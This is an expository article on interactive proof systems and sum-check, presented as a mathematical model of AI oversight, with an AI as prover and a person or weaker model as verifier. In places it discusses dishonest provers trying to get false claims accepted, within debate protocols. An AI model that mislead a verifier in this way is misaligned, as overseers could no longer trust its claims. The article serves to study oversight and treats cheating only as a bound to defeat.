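# Interactive proofs and stochastic oracles for checking probabilistic claims

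## Checking a claim one could not compute

An interactive proof is a procedure that lets a party with little computing power check an answer it could not have worked out alone. This party, the verifier, questions a much more powerful party, the prover, and accepts or rejects the prover's claim based on the replies. The verifier does not trust the prover. It relies on its own coin flips, which the prover cannot predict, and on questions that a lying prover will probably fail to answer consistently. Two groups of computer scientists introduced the idea independently in 1985. Since 2018, AI safety researchers have also used it as a model of oversight, in which an AI system is the prover and a person or a weaker model is the verifier.

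The early theory dealt with purely mathematical claims. Overseeing AI often involves other kinds of claims, such as whether a reader would find a contract clause fair. Because readers differ, such a claim is about probabilities, and it depends on a source of answers whose workings nobody can inspect. Defining exactly what it means to check such a claim takes a few terms, mostly from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that measures how much work a problem requires.

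### Decision problems, short proofs and coin flips

A decision problem is a yes-or-no question asked about every input of some kind, such as whether a given whole number is prime. Complexity theorists judge an algorithm by how its number of steps grows with the length n of the input. They count it as fast if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps stays below some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. The class P contains the decision problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time. The usual contrast is with exponential growth, such as 2ⁿ. For n = 100, a machine that performs a billion steps a second would finish n³ steps in a millisecond but would need about 40 trillion years for 2ⁿ steps.

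NP is the class of problems in which every yes answer has a short proof that a fast algorithm can check. *Probabilistic Proof Systems* (Goldreich, 2025), an introduction for lay readers, uses systems of equations as its running example. One such problem is whether any non-negative whole numbers satisfy x + y + z = 2, x − y ≥ 0, 2y + z ≤ 2 and z ≤ 1. The values x = 1, y = 1, z = 0 do, and anyone can confirm this by substitution. With 100 equations in 100 variables, finding a solution looks hopeless, but checking one by substitution is still easy. A solution that makes a claim checkable in this way is called a witness.

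The P versus NP question is whether finding a witness is ever fundamentally harder than checking one. It is still open, but Aaronson (2026) reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that in November 2026 the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of an algebraic analogue that theorists had long regarded as a warm-up.

PSPACE is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It contains NP, because a machine can try every possible witness in turn, erasing each failure before it writes down the next. It also contains the task of computing exact probabilities, which is important for checking claims about them. Suppose a fast procedure flips 100 coins and then answers yes or no. A machine can find the exact probability of a yes by running the procedure on all 2¹⁰⁰ coin sequences, one at a time, and counting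 the yeses. The count fits in a few dozen digits, but the run would take far too long to finish. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* sets out the standard belief that NP is strictly larger than P and PSPACE strictly larger than NP, along with the evidence for it.

A randomised algorithm can output yes on one run and no on the next for the same input, so it needs its own definition of correctness. By the usual convention, it solves a decision problem if it outputs yes with probability above 2/3 whenever the true answer is yes, and with probability below 1/3 whenever the true answer is no. BPP is the class of problems that some randomised algorithm solves in this sense in polynomial time. Any other fixed pair of thresholds, one above one half and one below, would define the same class, for a reason that also applies to interactive proofs.

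### One honest strategy, every dishonest one

Distrust is built into the definition of a proof system. Goldreich (2008), in *Probabilistic Proof Systems*, an earlier and more technical primer with the same title, points out that a verifier who trusted the prover would need no proof at all. The verifier's procedure is public and fixed in advance. The prover follows some strategy, meaning a rule that picks its next message from everything it has seen so far. Two numbers then describe how good the verifier's procedure is:

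- **Completeness c.** If the claim is true, there is a prover strategy that makes the verifier accept with probability at least c.
- **Soundness s.** If the claim is false, then for every prover strategy the verifier accepts with probability at most s.

The probabilities are over the coin flips made during the exchange, not over the claims. A soundness of 2/5 means that any false claim, however carefully chosen, has at most a 2/5 chance of being accepted. It is not the fraction of false claims accepted in practice. Since s is an upper bound on error, a smaller s is better. Some authors instead state the condition as a minimum probability of rejection.

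Neither number is enough alone, because a verifier that accepts everything has perfect completeness and one that rejects everything has perfect soundness. The verifier's decision gives information about the claim only if there is a gap between c and s. For example, a verifier that ignores the prover and flips a fair coin has c = s = 1/2, so its decision is unrelated to whether the claim is true.

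Completeness is a "there is" condition and soundness is a "for every" condition, so they also need different kinds of evidence. A designer can establish completeness by describing one honest strategy and showing that it works. Soundness requires a bound derived from the structure of the questions, without assumptions about how a dishonest prover thinks, because a verifier that has caught a thousand dishonest provers may still accept a false claim from the next one. This makes the definition attractive when the prover is an AI model. Training a model to get its claims accepted amounts to a search through strategies, and a bound that holds for every strategy covers any the search finds, but only as long as the real exchange matches the mathematical one.

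Completeness and soundness make different assumptions about the prover's computing power. Completeness, as Goldreich observes, does not limit the work the honest prover has to do, and the early theory let that prover be infinitely powerful. Real provers have limited computing power, so later researchers looked for doubly efficient protocols, in which the honest prover does little more work than solving the problem takes and the verifier does far less. Soundness holds even against a dishonest prover with unlimited time. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, call this statistical soundness and contrast it with computational soundness, which only rules out successful cheating by provers that run in polynomial time. A protocol with the weaker guarantee is called an argument system. It is often much more efficient, but its user must assume that no prover can solve certain hard problems,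 usually ones from cryptography.

### Why a gap is enough

Protocols rarely reach a tiny error in one run, but repetition can reduce it. If a protocol has c = 1 and s = 1/2, the verifier can run it k times with fresh coins and accept only if every run accepts. A true claim then always passes, while a false one passes with probability at most (1/2)^k, which is below 1% after seven runs and below one in a million after twenty.

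When true claims can fail as well, one bad run is no longer grounds for rejection, and the verifier takes a majority vote instead. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, proved completeness 3/5 and soundness 2/5 for a protocol with two competing provers. That sounds barely better than a coin flip. Suppose, though, that the verifier runs such a protocol n times. For a true claim the expected share of accepting runs is at least 0.6, and the majority goes wrong only if the actual share drops to 0.5 or lower, a shortfall of at least 0.1. Hoeffding's bound, a standard inequality for averages of independent trials, caps the probability of a shortfall of t or more at

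exp(−2nt²).

With t = 0.1, this bound is exp(−0.02n). To reduce it to 0.01, the verifier needs n ≥ ln(100)/0.02 = 230.3, so 231 runs. The same bound applies to false claims, whose expected share of acceptances is at most 0.4 and would have to rise by 0.1 to reach a majority. In 231 runs, a true claim with the minimum acceptance probability of 0.6 gets about 139 acceptances on average, a false claim with the maximum of 0.4 gets about 92, and a majority requires 116. The exact probability of a wrong majority in these cases is about 0.001, a tenth of the bound.

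| Completeness c | Soundness s | Runs for 1% error | Runs for one-in-a-million error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2/3 | 1/3 | 83 | 249 |
| 3/5 | 2/5 | 231 | 691 |
| 0.51 | 0.49 | 23,026 | 69,078 |

Across a row, cutting the error ten-thousandfold only triples the number of runs. Down a column, the number of runs grows quickly as the gap shrinks, because it scales with the inverse square of the gap. Theorists therefore ask for a constant gap, one that stays the same however long the input gets, so that the number of runs stays constant too. If the gap instead halved with every extra bit of input, it would be about 2⁻⁵⁰ for 50-bit inputs, and the verifier would need more than 10³¹ runs.

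A prover gains nothing by adapting its lies from one run to the next when the runs take place one after another, because the verifier flips new coins each time and the cap s applies to every run regardless of what came before. Hoeffding's bound therefore still holds, although it assumes independent runs. Running the copies in parallel is also safe under statistical soundness, but Goldreich warns that under computational soundness it does not always reduce the error. Repetition of either kind cannot remove a mistake that the verifier makes in the same way every time.

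### Three kinds of black box

The claims in Goldreich's lay introduction are self-contained. A system of equations, for example, contains everything needed to settle whether it has a solution. But a claim about what a human expert would say depends on information outside the claim itself. To include such claims in the theory, researchers give the computation an oracle, a black box that any party can query in one step without seeing how it works. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the oracle to represent human judgement, as well as search results, sensor readings and the output of outside software. Three kinds of oracle appear in the literature.

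A deterministic oracle is a fixed function. For example, anyone who checks a frozen copy of a land registry to see whether a given plot is mortgaged gets the same answer every time.

A stochastic oracle gives a fresh, independent random answer to each query. Suppose the question "does this study contain a clear methodological flaw?" goes each time to a reader picked at random from a large pool. If three quarters of the pool would say yes, each query returns yes with probability 3/4. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) state explicitly in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that answers to repeats of the same query are also independent. Brown-Cohen and colleagues adopted the model of human judgement as a stochastic oracle, which depends on that assumption.

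A random oracle is a function chosen at random once and then fixed. For example, it could be a table with about a million rows, one for each possible 20-bit question, where a coin flip determines the bit in each row. Nobody can predict a row's bit before it is first looked up, but every later lookup returns the same bit.

Despite their similar names, a stochastic oracle and a random oracle differ in how they answer a repeated question. Two answers from the pool of readers disagree with probability 2 × 3/4 × 1/4 = 3/8, while two look-ups in the table never disagree. The verifier can therefore estimate the true probability by repeating a query to a stochastic oracle. After 231 queries, the observed share of yes answers lies within ten percentage points of the true probability with about 98% confidence. A random oracle would return the same bit all 231 times. Once its table is full, a random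 oracle is a deterministic oracle with no pattern in its answers, and a theorem about random oracles does not carry over to stochastic ones without a separate argument.

With any of the three, soundness is relative to the oracle. A protocol can certify what a procedure would conclude from these readers' judgements, but not whether the readers are right.

### What the verifier is short of

A verifier is limited in some particular resource, and results that look alike can differ in which resource they save. The oldest limit is on running time. The original definition allows the verifier any polynomial number of steps, while the definition of doubly efficient protocols that Chen and colleagues use allows it little more time than it takes to read the input.

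In AI settings a limit on oracle queries often matters more, because each query may take an expert an hour, while computer time is cheap. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a long legal contract written by a language model. Every passage has to be right, since a misplaced comma can cost millions, but no one can pay experts to read the whole document for each training example. They want the number of human judgements not to grow with the length of the contract.

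Some verifiers may read only a limited number of bits of a written proof. Goldreich reports that any NP proof has a longer, redundant form that a verifier can check by reading just three bits, at places it picks at random. The verifier always accepts a correct proof of a true claim, and it rejects any alleged proof of a false claim with probability at least 0.49. Repeating the check seven times, which takes 21 bits in all, brings the chance of accepting a false claim below 1%, however long the proof is.

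Finally, a verifier may have access only to samples. A query lets it request a specific record, such as that of patient 4,417, while a sample gives it a record it did not choose, such as that of the next patient to arrive. Queries are much more useful because they let the verifier check directly where it suspects a lie.

### "Yes with probability at least 2/3"

In the protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the first prover opens by claiming that a procedure M, run on an input x, answers yes with probability at least 2/3, or P[M(x) = 1] ≥ 2/3. Holland and colleagues use the same opening claim. M might be a page of instructions for reviewing the research on caffeine and learning, with steps that require human judgement, such as "leave out any study with a clear methodological flaw". Different readers exclude different studies, so the review can answer yes or no, and the claim is about how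 often it answers yes.

The claim is about a probability, which cannot be determined from a single run. Since M solves a decision problem in the sense given earlier, this probability is promised to be either above 2/3 or below 1/3, and "false" means below 1/3. Without this promise, the verifier would sometimes have to distinguish 0.667 from 0.666, which would take millions of runs.

Given the promise, a verifier that can run M 83 times doesn't need a prover. It takes the majority answer and is wrong at most 1% of the time. Proofs are useful in two other situations. One is when running M takes too much work. If a single careful review involved 10,000 human judgements, 83 reviews would involve 830,000, and even one might be more than the verifier can manage.

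The other is that the probability is tiny. Suppose a procedure sets the 100 true-or-false variables of a logical formula by coin flips and answers yes if the formula comes out true. The probability of a yes is 2⁻¹⁰⁰ if exactly one setting works and zero if none does. A verifier that had tested a billion random settings every second since the Big Bang would have had about one chance in 3,000 of finding the one that works. If a working setting exists, a prover can settle the matter by sending it. If none exists, the prover has no setting to send, and researchers commonly believe that not every such formula has a short written proof.

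## Proofs with coin flips and conversation, 1985 to 1989

Someone writing a proof has to answer in advance every question a sceptical reader might ask. A lecturer has an easier job because the audience can interrupt. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff started from this observation in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems* (1985). They took NP to cover the proofs that can be written down in a book, and wanted a definition for proofs that can be "explained in class".

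However, interaction is useful only when the prover cannot predict the verifier's questions. Arora and Barak explain why in their draft textbook, *Computational Complexity* (2007). If the verifier flips no coins, the prover can work out every question beforehand and write down the whole exchange, which the verifier then checks like any written proof. Any claim proved this way was therefore already in NP.

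### Two papers from one conference

Goldwasser and colleagues' definition requires the error probability to fall below 1/nᵏ for every fixed k once the input length n is large enough. This is stricter than requiring a constant gap, but a protocol with a constant gap can meet it by repetition.

Their first example concerns the remainders that square numbers leave on division by some m. For m = 15, the squares of the eight numbers below 15 that share no factor with it leave remainder 1 or 4, each equally often. Suppose the prover claims that x = 2 is not the remainder of any of these squares. The verifier picks one of the eight numbers, r, at random and flips a coin. On heads it sends the remainder of r², and on tails the remainder of x·r². The prover has to say how the coin landed. Heads produces 1 or 4 and tails produces 2 or 8, so a prover that can recognise squares always answers correctly.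 If the claim were false, as it would be for x = 4, tails would also produce 1 or 4 equally often, and the prover could only guess.

Anyone can do this by hand for 15. For a large m with unknown factors, Goldwasser and colleagues knew of no efficient way to recognise squares. The factors of m would serve as a short written proof of the claim, but that proof gives the factors away. The researchers mainly wanted to know how much a proof reveals beyond the truth of the claim. They counted a proof as revealing nothing more if the verifier could have produced a realistic record of the conversation without the prover. Such proofs became known as zero-knowledge proofs. The exchange above meets this standard when the verifier is honest, because an honest verifier already knows how each coin landed. A dishonest verifier could instead send a number of its own choice and learn whether it is a square.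 To prevent this, Goldwasser and colleagues designed a longer protocol in which the verifier must first show that it made its number in one of the two permitted ways.

László Babai presented a separate version of the idea at the same conference. He wanted to place certain problems about groups of matrices, such as showing that a matrix does not belong to a given group, as close to NP as possible. In Babai's version the verifier is King Arthur, who is impatient and can flip coins, and the prover is the wizard Merlin, whom Arthur does not trust. In their fuller account, *Arthur–Merlin Games*, Babai and Moran (1988) describe the aim as proof by overwhelming statistical evidence. They compare it to testing whether a 300-digit number is prime with 1,000 independent random tests, each of which detects a composite number more than half the time. A composite number would pass all of them with probability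 below 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, far less than the chance of a hardware failure.

This kind of evidence is hard to pass on, because someone who reads the record later has to trust that Arthur's coins were random. Arthur and Merlin could have chosen the questions to suit the answers. Babai and Moran suggest that people might agree on a certified random string, such as the output of a Geiger counter, and record Merlin's reply to it for later readers. This works only if all of Arthur's coin flips come before Merlin's first message.

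### Public coins, private coins

The two versions differ in whether the prover sees the verifier's coin flips. The verifier of Goldwasser and colleagues uses private coins, computing its messages from them but keeping the flips hidden. Arthur uses public coins, and each of his messages consists of the flips he has just made. Merlin therefore knows everything Arthur knows, but he cannot predict later flips.

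Two classes of short public-coin proofs take their names from the order of the moves, both with completeness 2/3 and soundness 1/3:

- **MA.** Merlin sends a message, and then Arthur flips coins and uses them to check it. This is NP with a randomised checker, a form that Brown-Cohen and colleagues later carried over to debate.
- **AM.** Arthur sends a string of coin flips and Merlin replies. Arthur then applies a fixed test to the two messages, without flipping any more coins.

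In MA, Merlin must send his proof before he sees Arthur's coin flips, whereas in AM he sees them first and can adapt his reply to them, which gives a dishonest Merlin more opportunity to cheat.

Papadimitriou (1983) studied contests between a strategic player and pure chance in *Games Against Nature*, published in journal form in 1985. Feigenbaum (1998) explains in *Games, Complexity Classes, and Approximation Algorithms* that a claim counts as true in this model if the strategic player can win with probability at least 1/2, and as false otherwise. Papadimitriou proved that these games capture exactly PSPACE. They do not give a usable proof system, because the model has no gap between the winning probabilities for true and false claims that repetition could widen. Goldwasser and colleagues made the same objection in 1985, calling the result elegant but not an efficient way to communicate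 a proof. Arthur–Merlin games follow the same model but require such a gap.

### Two graphs and a hidden coin

The standard example of a proof with private coins is about graphs, which are sets of numbered points, some of them joined by lines. Two graphs are isomorphic if renumbering the points of one turns it into the other. A prover can show that two graphs are isomorphic by sending the renumbering. Showing that they are not isomorphic is harder, because the prover would have to rule out all n! renumberings of n points, and Arora and Barak list this problem as not known to be in NP. According to Rubinfeld and Lin's notes for a university course on randomness in computation, *Lecture 9* (2026), it was still unknown in March 2026 whether a polynomial-time algorithm exists for deciding whether two graphs are isomorphic, though they mention one that comes fairly close.

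In 1986 Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson, in *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity*, gave a protocol for the claim that graphs G₁ and G₂ are not isomorphic. Each round runs as follows:

1. The verifier flips a coin to choose G₁ or G₂, renumbers its points at random and sends the resulting graph H.
2. The prover replies with 1 or 2, naming the graph from which H came.
3. The verifier accepts if the reply matches its coin.

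Let G₁ be the path 1–2–3–4, and let G₂ be a star with point 1 joined to points 2, 3 and 4. Suppose the verifier sends a graph H with the lines 3–1, 1–4 and 4–2. No point of H has three lines, so H is not a star, and the prover replies 1. Comparing larger graphs may take enormous effort, but H is isomorphic to only one of G₁ and G₂, so a prover with unlimited time always answers correctly and completeness is 1.

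Suppose the claim is false because G₂ is the path 2–4–1–3. There are 12 ways to number a path on four points, and a random renumbering produces each with probability 1/12, whichever graph the verifier started from. H therefore contains no information about the coin, and every prover strategy succeeds with probability exactly 1/2. Repeating the protocol can make the probability of error arbitrarily small. Arora and Barak compare the protocol to a blind taste test of two colas, in which someone who cannot taste the difference will be right half the time.

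The verifier must keep its coin flip hidden, because a prover that saw the flip could repeat it back and win every round, even if the two graphs were identical.

### Why public coins are enough

Examples like this one made private coins look more powerful, and Goldwasser and colleagues wrote in 1985 that they believed AM was strictly weaker than their own class. But Goldwasser and Sipser (1986), in *Private Coins versus Public Coins in Interactive Proof Systems*, proved that public coins suffice. Any claim that has a private-coin proof with k messages also has a public-coin proof with at most k + 2.

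Arnon and Rothblum (2021), in *On Prover-Efficient Public-Coin Emulation of Interactive Proofs*, point out that the transformation to public coins increases the honest prover's running time by more than any polynomial factor. A designer of a doubly efficient protocol may therefore still have good reason to use private coins.

The graph problem shows how to do without the hidden coin. The method uses all pairs (H, σ) in which H is a renumbered copy of G₁ or G₂ and σ is a renumbering that leaves H unchanged. The path on four points has 12 copies, and each is left unchanged by two renumberings, one that does nothing and one that reverses the path, which makes 24 pairs. The star has 4 copies, one for each choice of centre, and each is left unchanged by the 6 rearrangements of its outer points, so it also yields 24 pairs. Any graph on n points yields n! pairs. If G₁ and G₂ are isomorphic, they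 yield the same n! pairs, and otherwise they yield 2·n! between them. To show that the graphs are not isomorphic, the prover only has to convince Arthur that the set of pairs is large, which requires no hidden coin.

Babai proved in his collapse theorem that a public-coin proof with any constant number of messages can be replaced by one with two, Arthur's followed by Merlin's. The main step turns a Merlin–Arthur exchange into an Arthur–Merlin one.

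Suppose Merlin's message is 100 bits long and that, for a false claim, any particular message passes Arthur's random check with probability at most 1/3. If Arthur simply revealed his coins first, Merlin could search all 2¹⁰⁰ messages for one that happens to pass. Arthur therefore reveals m independent strings of coins, and Merlin has to send a single message that passes the check for a majority of them. By Hoeffding's bound, any one bad message manages this with probability at most exp(−m/18). The probability that at least one of the 2¹⁰⁰ messages does is at most

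2¹⁰⁰ · exp(−m/18),

which falls below 1% at m = 1,331. If Merlin had been committed to his message in advance, 83 strings would have been enough. An honest Merlin sends the message he would have sent anyway and almost certainly passes.

In a longer game, Arthur–Merlin–Arthur–Merlin, swapping the middle two moves leaves two Arthur moves followed by two Merlin moves, and each pair merges into one message. Every swap multiplies the number of copies of the game that the players run in parallel, so this method works for a fixed number of moves but not when the number grows with the input. Babai and Moran proved a speedup theorem for that case. After each swap, Arthur picks one copy at random, and play continues only on that copy. This halves the number of moves, and one can repeat the halving any constant number of times.

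Babai and Moran also use the collapse to derive a result of Boppana, Håstad and Zachos about logical formulas that no setting of the variables makes true. If AM contained, for every such formula, a proof that it can never be true, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to AM. Most theorists believe that this hierarchy, a sequence of classes above NP, never ends, so proving that no setting works probably requires a conversation whose length grows with the formula.

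### Proving that a set is large

The set lower bound protocol is the tool for convincing Arthur that a set is large. Arora and Barak name it after Goldwasser and Sipser, and Babai and Moran trace its central idea to earlier work by Sipser. The protocol is also a first way to check a claim about a probability.

Let M be a procedure that flips 60 coins and then answers yes or no, and let S be the set of 60-bit strings that lead to a yes. Suppose that S has either at least 2³⁰ members or at most 2²⁹, and that the prover claims it has at least 2³⁰. If the claim is true, M answers yes with probability at least 2⁻³⁰, or about one in a billion, and if it is false, the probability is at most half that. A verifier that ran M on fresh coins would need about a billion runs to expect a single yes, and tens of billions to distinguish the two cases reliably. The prover cannot prove the claim by sending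 one string that leads to a yes, since such strings may exist in both cases.

The verifier instead uses a random hash function h, which turns each 60-bit string into a 31-bit one. For each output bit, it picks a random subset of the 60 input positions and one extra random bit. The output bit is 1 if the chosen input bits and the extra bit add up to an odd number, and 0 otherwise. Specifying h takes 31 × 61 = 1,891 coin flips, whereas a completely random function would require a table with 2⁶⁰ rows. Any given string lands on the all-zero output with probability 2⁻³¹, and any two different strings both land there with probability 2⁻⁶². Theorists call such hash functions pairwise independent, because any two outputs behave like independent random strings, although larger groups of outputs need not.

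The protocol has two messages and a check:

1. The verifier draws h at random and sends it to the prover.
2. The prover looks for a member x of S for which h(x) is all zeros, and sends it.
3. The verifier computes h(x) and runs M once, using x as the coin flips. It accepts if h(x) is all zeros and M answers yes.

A prover cannot fake a suitable x, so it can succeed only if some member of S lands on the all-zero output.

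If the claim is false, S has at most 2²⁹ members, and each lands there with probability 2⁻³¹. The probability that at least one lands there is at most the sum of these probabilities, 2²⁹ × 2⁻³¹ = 1/4.

If the claim is true, we can consider just 2³⁰ members of S, since any others can only help the prover. The probabilities that each lands on zeros now add up to 2³⁰ × 2⁻³¹ = 1/2, but this sum counts a hash function more than once if it sends several members to zeros. To correct for this, we subtract, for every pair, the probability that both members land on zeros. This removes all the overcounting, because a hash function that sends j members to zeros is then counted j − j(j−1)/2 times, which is at most 1. There are fewer than 2⁵⁹ pairs, each with probability 2⁻⁶², so we subtract less than 1/8. The prover therefore succeeds with probability at least 1/2 − 1/8 = 3/8.

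Rubinfeld and Lin state both bounds for a set of any size. If a is the number of members divided by the number of possible outputs, then

a − a²/2 ≤ P[some member lands on zeros] ≤ a.

The output length matters. With 30 bits instead of 31, both bounds in the example would be 1/2 and the gap would vanish.

With c = 3/8 and s = 1/4, a majority vote is useless because even true claims usually fail a round. The verifier instead accepts if the share of successful rounds exceeds the midpoint, 5/16. By Hoeffding's bound, 590 rounds bring the error below 1%, and acceptance then requires at least 185 successes. The verifier can send all 590 hash functions at once, since whether a suitable x exists in a round depends only on that round's coins. This makes the whole exchange an AM proof in which the verifier runs M at most 590 times.

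The verifier leaves the search to the prover. Requiring h(x) to be all zeros gives 31 linear equations in 60 unknown bits, which almost always have 2²⁹ solutions. A prover with no better method has to try up to 537 million strings for each hash function.

Babai and Moran show that a protocol of this type can separate sizes that differ by any fixed percentage, not just by a factor of two. One way is to count lists of members instead of single members. If one set is 10% larger than another, it yields 1.1⁸ ≈ 2.1 times as many lists of eight members, so the factor-of-two protocol applies to the lists.

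All of this assumes that x contains all of M's randomness, which is still true if M consults a deterministic oracle. With a stochastic oracle, however, a second run with the same 60 coin flips may end differently, so there is no longer a fixed set of strings that lead to a yes.

### What an upper bound needs

The protocol can prove that a probability is large, but not that it is small. Suppose the prover claims that S has at most 2²⁹ members when it really has 2³⁰. When the verifier asks for a member that lands on zeros, the prover can reply that none exists. The verifier can't tell whether the prover found nothing or is withholding what it found.

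Proving a lower bound on the number of strings that lead to a no is not a practical way to bound S from above. That number is 2⁶⁰ minus the size of S, and it differs between the two cases by only about one part in two billion, far too little for the protocol to detect with a reasonable amount of work. A known total helps more when it is a product. For a graph on n points, the number of distinct copies times the number of renumberings that leave the graph unchanged is always n!. Babai and Moran use this to bound the number of a graph's symmetries from above, by having Merlin prove that the graph has many copies.

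A more general method needs a random member x of S that the verifier knows and the prover does not. Suppose S has either at most 2²⁹ or at least 2³¹ members, and the prover claims it is the smaller size. The verifier draws a random hash function h with 30-bit outputs, sends h and h(x), and asks the prover to name x. Let j be the number of other members of S with the same hash value as x. If S is small, the expected value of j is at most 1/2. A prover that picks at random among the j + 1 candidates is right with probability 1/(j + 1), which is at least 1 − j/2, so on average it succeeds at least 3/4 of the time. If S is large, the prover can do no better than to fix one guess for each of the 2³⁰ hash values. Those guesses are correct for at most 2³⁰ of the 2³¹ or more possible choices of x, so the prover succeeds with probability at most 1/2.

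The private-coin graph protocol is a small case of the same method. Its set consists of the graphs H could have come from, and has one member if G₁ and G₂ are not isomorphic and two if they are. The verifier has a secret random member of this set because it made H itself. But it would need about a billion runs of M to find a member of S on its own, and a member supplied by the prover would not be secret. The method researchers found in 1990 avoids this problem by using algebra to verify the exact size of the set.

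## Verifying an exact probability by algebra, from 1990

Suppose a randomised procedure is fully written down and consults no oracle. If it flips k coins, all 2ᵏ sequences of flips are equally likely, so the probability that it answers yes is the number of sequences that lead to a yes, divided by 2ᵏ. Checking the probability therefore only requires checking that count.

The protocols of the 1980s could only separate counts that differed by some fixed percentage. *Algebraic Methods for Interactive Proof Systems* (Lund, Fortnow and colleagues, 1990) showed how a prover can prove the exact count. A verifier can then reject a claim of 1,000,001 when the true count is 1,000,000, and upper bounds are no harder to prove than lower bounds.

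The result surprised the field because most theorists had believed that interactive proofs could prove little beyond NP. Babai gives the dates in *E-mail and the unexpected power of interaction*. On 27 November 1989, Noam Nisan told a few friends by e-mail that several provers, kept apart from one another, could prove counts of this kind. By 11 December, Nisan, Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow and Howard Karloff had a version with a single prover, which they announced two days later. Adi Shamir extended it to all of PSPACE on 26 December.

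### Turning a formula into a polynomial

Let M flip three coins, x₁, x₂ and x₃, each 0 or 1, and answer yes if "(x₁ or x₂) and x₃" is true. M answers yes on three of the eight possible sequences, 101, 011 and 111, so the probability of a yes is 3/8.

Three rules translate such a formula into arithmetic. "Not a" becomes 1 − a, "a and b" becomes ab, and "a or b" becomes a + b − ab. The example turns into

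g(x₁, x₂, x₃) = (x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂)x₃.

When the variables are 0 or 1, g is 1 if the formula is true and 0 if it is false, so adding up g over all eight settings gives the number that make the formula true, 3. The protocol also depends on g's values at inputs such as x₁ = 5, which don't correspond to true or false.

For a longer procedure, the usual construction adds a variable for each intermediate result and a condition that forces the variable to take the right value. Each coin sequence then determines exactly one setting of the added variables, so the count stays the same.

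All arithmetic is modulo a prime p, so only the remainder after division by p matters. Modulo 101, for example, 780 equals 73 and −23 equals 78. The numbers from 0 to p − 1 with this arithmetic form a finite field, where you can add, subtract, multiply, and divide by anything except 0. The prime must be larger than any possible count, or two different counts could leave the same remainder.

The degree of a polynomial in a variable is the highest power of that variable in it. Two different polynomials in one variable, both of degree at most d, agree at no more than d points, because their difference has at most d zeros. For instance, two different straight lines cross at most once, so at a random point modulo 101 they disagree with probability at least 100/101.

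The proof replaces logical formulas with polynomials because polynomials make small differences easier to detect. Two truth tables with 2⁶⁰ rows may differ in a single row, which a verifier checking random rows would almost never find. Two low-degree polynomials that differ at that row also differ at nearly every other point over a large field, so checking one random point is usually enough to tell them apart.

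### Three rounds modulo 101

The protocol, now called sum-check, replaces one variable with a random number in each round. The prover claims that g sums to 3 over the eight settings.

1. The prover leaves X₁ open, adds up g over both values of x₂ and x₃, and sends the result, X₁ + 1. The verifier checks that its values at 0 and 1 add up to the claim: 1 + 2 = 3. It then picks a random challenge, 5. The prover now has to show that the remaining sum, with x₁ = 5, is 5 + 1 = 6.
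2. The prover leaves X₂ open, adds up over x₃ and sends 5 − 4X₂. The values at 0 and 1 are 5 and 1, which add up to 6. The verifier's next challenge is 7, and 5 − 28 = −23, or 78 modulo 101.
3. The prover sends 78X₃, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 78. The challenge is 10, and 780 leaves remainder 73.
4. No sum remains. The verifier computes g(5, 7, 10) = (5 + 7 − 35) × 10 = −230 for itself. This is 73 modulo 101, as the prover's messages implied, and the verifier accepts.

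An honest prover always passes, so completeness is 1. The verifier evaluated g at a single point. With 60 variables, the sum would have 2⁶⁰ terms, but the verifier would still need only 60 short rounds and one evaluation of g.

### A prover who claims 4

Now let the prover claim that the sum is 4, which would make the probability 1/2. It can't send the true first polynomial, because the values of X₁ + 1 at 0 and 1 add up to 3. It has to send some other line whose values add up to 4, such as 2X₁ + 1. If the verifier picks the same challenges as before, the exchange might go like this:

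| Round | True polynomial | Polynomial sent | Verifier's check | Challenge | True value | Value implied |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | X₁ + 1 | 2X₁ + 1 | 1 + 3 = 4 | 5 | 6 | 11 |
| 2 | 5 − 4X₂ | X₂ + 5 | 5 + 6 = 11 | 7 | 78 | 12 |
| 3 | 78X₃ | 12X₃ | 0 + 12 = 12 | 10 | 73 | 19 |

Every intermediate check succeeds, but each one leaves the prover with a new false claim to defend. At the end, the verifier computes 73, but the prover's messages imply 19, so the verifier rejects.

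The prover escapes only if a challenge lands where the false line crosses the true one. In this run the lines cross at 0 in every round, so a challenge of 0 would have turned the false claim into a true one, and the prover could have been honest from then on. A cleverer prover can move the crossing point, but it cannot create a second one. Its best chance over three rounds is therefore 1 − (100/101)³, or 2.94%, just under the simpler bound of 3/101. For m variables, degree at most d in each and a field of p numbers, Goldreich (2018), in *On Doubly-Efficient Interactive Proof Systems*, states the bound as

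soundness error ≤ md/p.

The verifier must also check the degree of each polynomial. A polynomial of degree 100 can agree with X₁ + 1 everywhere except at 1 and take the value 3 there. Its values at 0 and 1 add up to 4 instead of 3, and a prover that sent it would go undetected with probability 100/101.

A larger prime reduces the error without repeating the protocol. For a formula in 60 variables with degree at most 1,000 in each, the prime 2⁶¹ − 1 brings the bound below one in 30 trillion. The protocol can also check the claim that no setting of the variables makes a formula true, since this means the count is 0. That check takes one round per variable. In the journal version, Lund, Fortnow and colleagues (1992) remark that theirs seems to be the first interactive proof whose number of rounds has to grow with the input.

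### Merging two claims into one

The original protocol verified the permanent of a matrix of 0s and 1s instead of counting coin sequences directly. If the matrix records which of N workers can do which of N jobs, the permanent is the number of ways to give every worker a different job they can do. Leslie Valiant had shown in 1979 that all counting problems of the kind discussed here can be rewritten as permanents.

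The permanent of an N × N matrix is a sum of permanents of smaller matrices, one for each job the first worker could take. If the prover lies about the total, it must lie about at least one of the smaller permanents, but the verifier doesn't know which. Checking every one in the same way would lead to N! cases.

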